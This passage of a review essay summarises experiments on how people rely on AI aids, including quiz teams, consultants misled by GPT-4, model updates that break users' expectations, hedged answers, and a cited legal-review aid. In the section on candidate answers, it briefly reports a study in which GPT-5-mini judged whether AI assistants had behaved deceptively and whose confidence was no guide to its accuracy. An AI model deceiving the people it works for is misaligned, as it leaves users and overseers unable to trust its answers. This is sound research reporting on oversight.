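The results were much the same for participants who didn't know who was flying, so the label "AI" can't explain the gap. Kandul and colleagues attribute it to the way the AI flew. People tended to steady the ship above the landing pad and then lower it. The AI usually came down outside the flags and slid along the ground between them. Someone who has only tried the first method would expect a ship heading away from the pad to fail.

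Participants got no feedback on their predictions, so they could not learn that this was normal for the AI. A few corrected examples might have improved their predictions. The experiment also used only one AI system, and a system that flew more like a person might have been easier to predict.

### Quiz players with two AI teammates

People did much better in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), which reports on two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced human competitors. Each team also had two AI systems, chosen from 16 that entrants had built with models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

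In one part of the game, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw both AI systems' answers with their confidence and a short explanation, and then gave a final answer. The first answers were right 43% of the time and a randomly chosen AI system 59%, but the final answers were right 82% of the time. Someone who always picked a right answer when either AI system had one would have reached only 78%. In 1,440 such decisions, teams gave up a right answer for a wrong one on 1.7% of the opportunities to do so, and missed 3.9% of their opportunities to replace a wrong answer with an AI system's right one.

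These low rates partly reflect how seldom the players faced a difficult choice.

| First answer | Did an AI system agree with it? | Opportunities | Ended in an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | At least one did | 604 | 0.5% |
| Right | Neither did | 62 | 12.9% |
| Wrong, but an AI system had the right answer | One did | 31 | 64.5% |
| Wrong, but an AI system had the right answer | Neither did | 967 | 2.0% |

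The counts add up to more than 1,440, so the breakdown is approximate. When a team had the right answer, at least one AI system usually agreed with it, and the team had little reason to change. When neither agreed, the team gave up its right answer about one time in eight. When one AI system repeated the team's mistake and the other had the right answer, the team usually kept the mistake, and those 31 cases account for about half of the missed opportunities. Like the participants in Lu and Yin's experiments, the players treated agreement as a sign of accuracy.

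The low rate of missed opportunities is also weak evidence that players knew when to trust the AI systems. About half the time, teams had no answer or weren't confident in one, and in 96% of those cases they adopted an AI system's answer. A team that did so without thinking would miss almost no opportunities.

Even so, players showed skill when the two AI systems disagreed and only one was right. Their rate of choosing the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. Choosing by the systems' stated confidence was little better than chance.

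Several features of the game made this easier than predicting how a chatbot will do. Players saw the answer before they decided whether to use it, and quiz experts can often recognize an answer they couldn't recall. They could also check it against the clues. One team dropped an answer that one AI system had given with 95% confidence because the other system, which was 80% confident in a different answer, had cited the text of the question. The second answer was right. Players could also compare the two systems' answers and see each system's record build up from round to round.

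In the other part of the game, teams had to judge an AI system before seeing its answer. A moderator read a question clue by clue, and any player or AI system could interrupt to answer. After a wrong answer, the whole team was shut out of that question and could lose points. Teams could mute an AI system for the rest of the game. One team did so after its AI system interrupted a question that began with a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. The system answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, but the correct answer was Christ.

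Gor and colleagues estimate that muting helped eight of the nine teams, which gained 79% of what they could have gained with perfect foresight. Teams muted more on topics where the AI systems were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning. They could learn a system's limits from its mistakes, but they muted at the best moment only 9% of the time and too late 73% of the time, when those mistakes might already have lost them points.

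### Expectations that go out of date

The lessons a user learns this way apply to the version of the aid that she used. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor with a program that predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. The program is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. Then the developer installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. Her decisions about those patients may get worse even though the program is more accurate overall.

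Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game in which online workers checked objects for defects with help from an AI assistant called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time. Workers who accepted Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead have the object checked perfectly, which earned nothing. Accepting every answer also earned nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares. After 75 of the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers, Marvin now failed only on some of the objects it used to get wrong, such as small blue squares. For others, it began to fail on objects it used to get right.

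The researchers measure the difference with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. The table applies the game's payments to an invented set of 100 objects. The worker has learned to accept Marvin's answer on exactly the 80 that the old version gets right.

| | Old version | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
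| Right answers out of 100 | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| Right answers among the 80 she accepts | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| Compatibility score | – | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Earnings if she keeps her habits | $3.20 | $3.20 | $0.20 |
| Earnings if she accepts every answer | $0.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Earnings once she has learned the new limits | $3.20 | $3.40 | $3.40 |

After the incompatible update, she would earn more by accepting everything than by relying on what she knows about the old version. Workers in the experiment also did worse after an incompatible update than they would have with the old, less accurate version. Compatible updates improved their results. The workers could learn the new limits because they saw the result of every decision, but a user who gets no feedback could keep her old habits indefinitely.

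An update can be incompatible even if the developer's method stays the same. When Bansal and colleagues retrained models on 5,000 examples instead of 200, the models became more accurate but kept only 40% to 76% of the old versions' right answers. Penalizing new errors during training made updates more compatible, at first with little loss of accuracy, but further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy more.

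The limits of language models can change a lot from one generation to the next. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes such a change on the foundation's first test, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples on a coloured grid. Language models that answered without reasoning step by step did badly on it, even when developers trained them on much more data. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason before answering, then did much better. A user who had learned that language models fail such puzzles could no longer rely on that knowledge.

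The foundation's third test consists of small games on a similar grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the actions do and how to win. People can solve all of the games, most of them within a few minutes, but leading AI models scored below 1% in March 2026. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so it isn't the share of games solved.

In March, someone who judged AI models by what people find easy would have wrongly expected them to do well at these games. If she learned from their failure, her new expectation would apply only to the models of that time.

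It is also hard to know what a newer model's higher score on such a test means for other tasks. The foundation believes that leading models had, in effect, practised for its two earlier tests, whether or not their developers intended it. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used those puzzles' number code for colours without having been given it. *ARC-AGI-3* keeps the games used for scoring private to make such practice harder. If a model succeeds because it has trained on many similar games, its score is a poor guide to how it will handle an unfamiliar accounting program, and a user who sees only the score can't tell whether the model succeeded for that reason.

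## Consultants with GPT-4 and the effect of fluent answers

People might judge a language model better in their own line of work than on puzzles or parenting questions, because they know what a good answer looks like. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) studied 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants working in their own field, using GPT-4 as it was in April 2023. The results first appeared in a working paper that year, which introduced the idea of the jagged frontier. Later models might well solve the case that GPT-4 got wrong, but the experiment can still show how skilled people respond when a model is wrong about their own subject.

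### A business case that GPT-4 got wrong

About half of the consultants worked on tasks that GPT-4 did well, such as inventing a shoe for a neglected market and writing a press release for it. Those with GPT-4 completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and wrote better answers than those without it.

The other 373 had a task that the researchers had designed to be outside GPT-4's ability. The researchers based it on the kind of business case the firm uses in job interviews, then tested and revised it several times. Participants had to advise the head of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but the interviews contained details that changed its meaning. To take an invented example, a spreadsheet might show one brand growing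 fastest, while a manager mentions in an interview that most of the growth came from a single order that won't be repeated. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when given the instructions and all the material, so a consultant had to guide it to get a correct one.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after training in how to use it effectively. The training consisted of videos and documents.

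| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the advice (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Both groups with GPT-4 were right significantly less often than the group without it. They had good reason to try hard, because the firm told supervisors who the best performers were, and the worst 5% lost a form of recognition that affects annual bonuses.

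The training may have made matters worse, though the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be chance (p = 0.08). On the shoe tasks, it slightly improved the quality of people's answers (p = 0.014). Perhaps it led people to use GPT-4 more for everything, which would help on tasks the model did well and do harm on tasks it did badly. The shorter working time fits this explanation. Unlike the lessons on traffic scenes, this training taught people how to get good results from the model and did not tailor its advice to particular kinds of cases.

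### How many consultants noticed

Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that consultants tended to rely on GPT-4 too much, and that the limits of its ability were not obvious to them. Their main results don't directly measure whether any consultant suspected the model was wrong, so the evidence comes from the final recommendations.

Without GPT-4, about 84.5% of each group would presumably have chosen the right brand. On balance, access to the model led about one in six of these people to a wrong answer, or nearly three in ten if they had also had the training. Most consultants who could solve the case alone therefore still solved it. Some may have noticed GPT-4's mistake. Others may have reached their own conclusion before consulting it, or used it only to write up their advice.

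Each consultant also worked on only one set of tasks. Nobody had to decide whether to use GPT-4 for the shoes but not for the brands, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether people can tell the two kinds of task apart. The experiment also included only one case outside GPT-4's ability, and the researchers chose that case because GPT-4 failed on it. The experiment is good evidence that a wrong answer can mislead people who have the skill and documents to correct it, but weaker evidence about how often this happens at work.

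The assignment required participants to choose a brand, which was beyond GPT-4, and to write persuasively, which it did well. A consultant who saw it produce an impressive page of advice could easily have concluded that it had interpreted the spreadsheet correctly.

### Why a wrong answer can read well

A junior colleague who hadn't understood the spreadsheet would probably reveal it. Her memo might be short or vague, or she might ask a question that showed what she had missed. Her manager would then know which parts to check.

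A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next, which it learned to do from an enormous amount of competent writing. It uses the same procedure whether or not the resulting claim is true, so it can write a wrong answer with the same grammar, structure and confident tone as a right one, without the cues that would show that a person was unsure.

The ratings of the consultants' advice are a partial test. The graders, who were consultants and business students, did not know which brand was right and judged only how clear, persuasive and coherent each recommendation was. The table separates right recommendations from wrong ones. The figures for the GPT-4 groups are approximate, because each is the average without AI plus the researchers' estimated effect.

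| | Right brand | Wrong brand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4 with training | 7.4 | 6.8 |

Without AI, wrong recommendations were slightly less coherent than right ones, although only 20 people in that group were wrong. With GPT-4, wrong recommendations were more coherent than right ones in one group and less coherent in the other, so coherence was no longer a useful cue. Wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 were also more coherent than right ones written without it, so a manager who preferred the more polished of two memos could easily choose the wrong brand.

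These ratings are of the advice that consultants submitted, which may differ a good deal from what GPT-4 wrote. Researchers have to vary the model's wording to learn how it affects users.

### Longer explanations, expressions of doubt and confident errors

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's internal confidence. Participants read the model's answer to a question, with an explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The calibration gap is the difference between these estimates and the model's internal confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well people and the model separate right answers from wrong ones.

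Suppose a model is 90% confident in eight answers and 40% confident in two others, but explains all ten in the same assured style. A reader might give every answer an 85% chance of being right. That is close to the model's average of 80%, but she would be far too confident in the two doubtful answers and unable to pick them out.

People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps shrank when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence. The model's internal confidence therefore contained useful information that its normal wording did not convey.

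In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and let some of them see answers from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, people were less confident in the system, agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers themselves, though they still followed some wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could be due to chance. First-person doubt may work better because it resembles what an unsure colleague would say, though the experiment did not test this.

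Such doubts help people choose which answers to reject only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones, which depends on how well the model's confidence separates the two. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to judge whether AI assistants had behaved deceptively in 306 recorded conversations and tasks. (This is a different group from the Xu and colleagues who studied distorted pictures.) The model was right about 77% of the time, but its confidence separated right judgements from wrong ones no better than chance (AUC of about 0.5), so hedges based on it would have appeared about as often on right judgements as on wrong ones. The researchers tried 19 ways to measure confidence and several ways to adjust it, and none did noticeably better.

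Confident mistakes can also change how people treat later answers, if they discover the mistakes. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues had participants bet on whether an AI system's answers were right, given its stated confidence. Even a few high-confidence errors reduced participants' trust and their success at betting, and both recovered very slowly.

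The drop in success suggests that participants had become more cautious in general, rather than just learning which answers to doubt. While the consultants were choosing a brand, nobody told them that GPT-4 was wrong.

### Fewer people admit that they don't know

Without feedback, a fluent answer may even stop people from recognizing that they themselves don't know the answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, on questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. Few people write about such details, so a language model is likely to make them up. The experiments used Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got these questions wrong almost every time. Several stronger models often answered them correctly, though they all failed on the hardest one.

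Participants answered six questions and could decline to answer any of them. In the first experiment, they declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask for its answer. In a second experiment, which repeated the first with prepared wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the third, researchers also measured confidence and told some participants that they would earn 10 cents for each right answer and lose 10 cents for each wrong one.

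| | No AI, no money at stake | AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Right | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Confidence (out of 100) | 30 | 76 | 38 | 74 |

With these payments, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. If the confidence ratings are read as percentages, people with access to AI were confident enough to justify answering almost everything. They overestimated their accuracy, with an average confidence of 74 when only 17% of their answers were right, but they did not ignore the cost of a mistake.

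Payments made people somewhat more careful. They asked for the AI's answer on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and they were right more often. In the fourth experiment, reminding people of the payments before each question raised their refusal rate from 2% to 8% when AI was available, but people without AI refused 41% of the time. The results were similar when the AI's answer appeared unrequested, as search engine summaries do.

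The AI was usually wrong, so the researchers argue that people's readiness to answer can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants did not know that the questions had been chosen to make it fail. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on questions about films could reasonably expect a right answer, especially if she assumes that a detail any viewer can see must be easy for the AI too.

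The experiments also did not vary how the AI's answers were written. Having any answer at all, even a single hesitant word, might make people less willing to decline. The results therefore fit the idea that fluency hides a model's limits, but they don't show how much of the effect comes from fluency.

### Two candidate answers

An aid could show its uncertainty by giving a second possible answer, much as a prediction set gives several labels. Xu and colleagues tested this on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, drawn from sets on general knowledge, science, logic, long stories and deception. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and then gave their own. On the 122 questions in the final test, people alone were right 28.4% of the time, the model 37.7%, and people who saw the two answers 38.3%.

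| | Questions | People alone | With two candidates | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 (p = 0.006) |
| Model wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 (p = 0.213) |

The researchers attribute the smaller gain to overreliance. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

This interpretation is tentative. Judging by the reported margins of error, a 12-point difference between the two gains would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The candidates also didn't make people less accurate on average when the model was wrong, unlike the bad predictions that misled the nursing students. People without help missed four in five of these questions, so many who adopted a wrong suggestion would have been wrong anyway.

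Even an ideal user might gain less when the model was wrong, because the right answer could then appear only as the second candidate, if it appeared at all. A user who could not solve the question herself would often have no correct answer to choose. In some kinds of question, people also seemed to fix on the first candidate and overlook a correct second one.

Individual questions provide better evidence of harm. On 18 questions where neither candidate was right, most participants still found the right answer. But on 15 other such questions, most were wrong with the candidates on the screen, although most had been right without them.

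Xu and colleagues suggest that the effort of checking answers explains the pattern. For a question about a long story, a reader can use a candidate answer to find the relevant passage and see whether the answer fits. For a tedious logic problem, checking the candidate may take as much work as solving the problem, so she is tempted to accept it. This resembles the finding that explanations of mazes reduced overreliance when people could trace the path. However, the researchers formed this explanation after reading the questions in these groups and did not test it by making some answers easier to check.

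### Law students and cited court documents

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an aid, and one of their main aims was to make checking easy. If a company sues someone over a debt and the person doesn't respond, a court can issue a default judgment in the company's favour. Staff first have to check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, they spend about four minutes on each case, and the files average about 55 pages.

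For each requirement, the aid finds the relevant pages and asks a language model, GPT-4.1, to extract the quotations and tables it needs. A program then looks for each extract in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model then recommends whether to treat the requirement as satisfied, with a short explanation that cites the remaining extracts. To check a claim that the last payment was on 4 December 2022, the user can open the cited page and find the sentence highlighted.

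The researchers tested the aid with 66 law students, not court staff. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Students with the aid were about 5 percentage points more accurate on the requirements than those without it (p = 0.0001) and took 26% less time. They were slightly more accurate than the aid alone on six of the seven requirements, though this could be due to chance.

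Students using the aid caught most of its mistakes and rejected few of its right recommendations. The reported accuracies imply that the aid was wrong in roughly 100 of 1,428 decisions and that the students made about 90 errors. If they corrected more than half of the aid's mistakes, between about 40 and 90 of their errors came from rejecting right recommendations. They would then have rejected about 3% to 7% of the right recommendations, compared with more than half of the wrong ones.

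Students without the aid still did slightly better on the decisions it got wrong, so the aid misled some people here too. But it was right often enough that the benefits outweighed the harm.

### Whether checkable evidence explains the difference

The citations probably helped. Accuracy improved most on requirements that involved searching many pages for a specific fact, such as the date of the last payment (78% right without the aid, 88% with it). On such tasks, checking a proposed answer takes much less time than finding one.

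But the experiment had no group that saw the same recommendations without citations, so it can't separate the effect of the citations from that of the recommendations. The students also had advantages that Xu and colleagues' participants lacked. They could do the task well alone, with 78% to 97% of their decisions right on each requirement, and they had just been trained in it, so they could have caught wrong recommendations without opening a citation. Xu and colleagues had picked questions on which their model had low confidence, and people answering alone got most of them wrong.

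The consultants are a better comparison for the students, because both groups could usually solve their task alone and had all the documents. The consultants' accuracy fell with GPT-4, while the students' accuracy rose with the legal AI aid. Much of this difference comes from the choice of cases, because the researchers designed the consulting case so that GPT-4 would fail, while the legal AI aid was right in about 93% of its decisions. When that aid was wrong, having it slightly lowered the students' accuracy too.

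The students also had ten minutes per case, which gave them more opportunity to check than court staff have. When Worledge and colleagues audited 92 requests for default judgment, they found serious defects in six, yet the court had granted all 92. Staff with four minutes per case might open fewer citations, and might check less as they get used to an aid that is nearly always right. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court that could show whether this happens.

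Citations also help readers catch only some kinds of mistake. A reader can use a citation to confirm that a document contains a statement, but not that the aid considered everything else that matters. If GPT-4 had cited the spreadsheet for its choice of brand, a consultant could have confirmed every figure but would still have had to read the interviews to discover why the figures were misleading.
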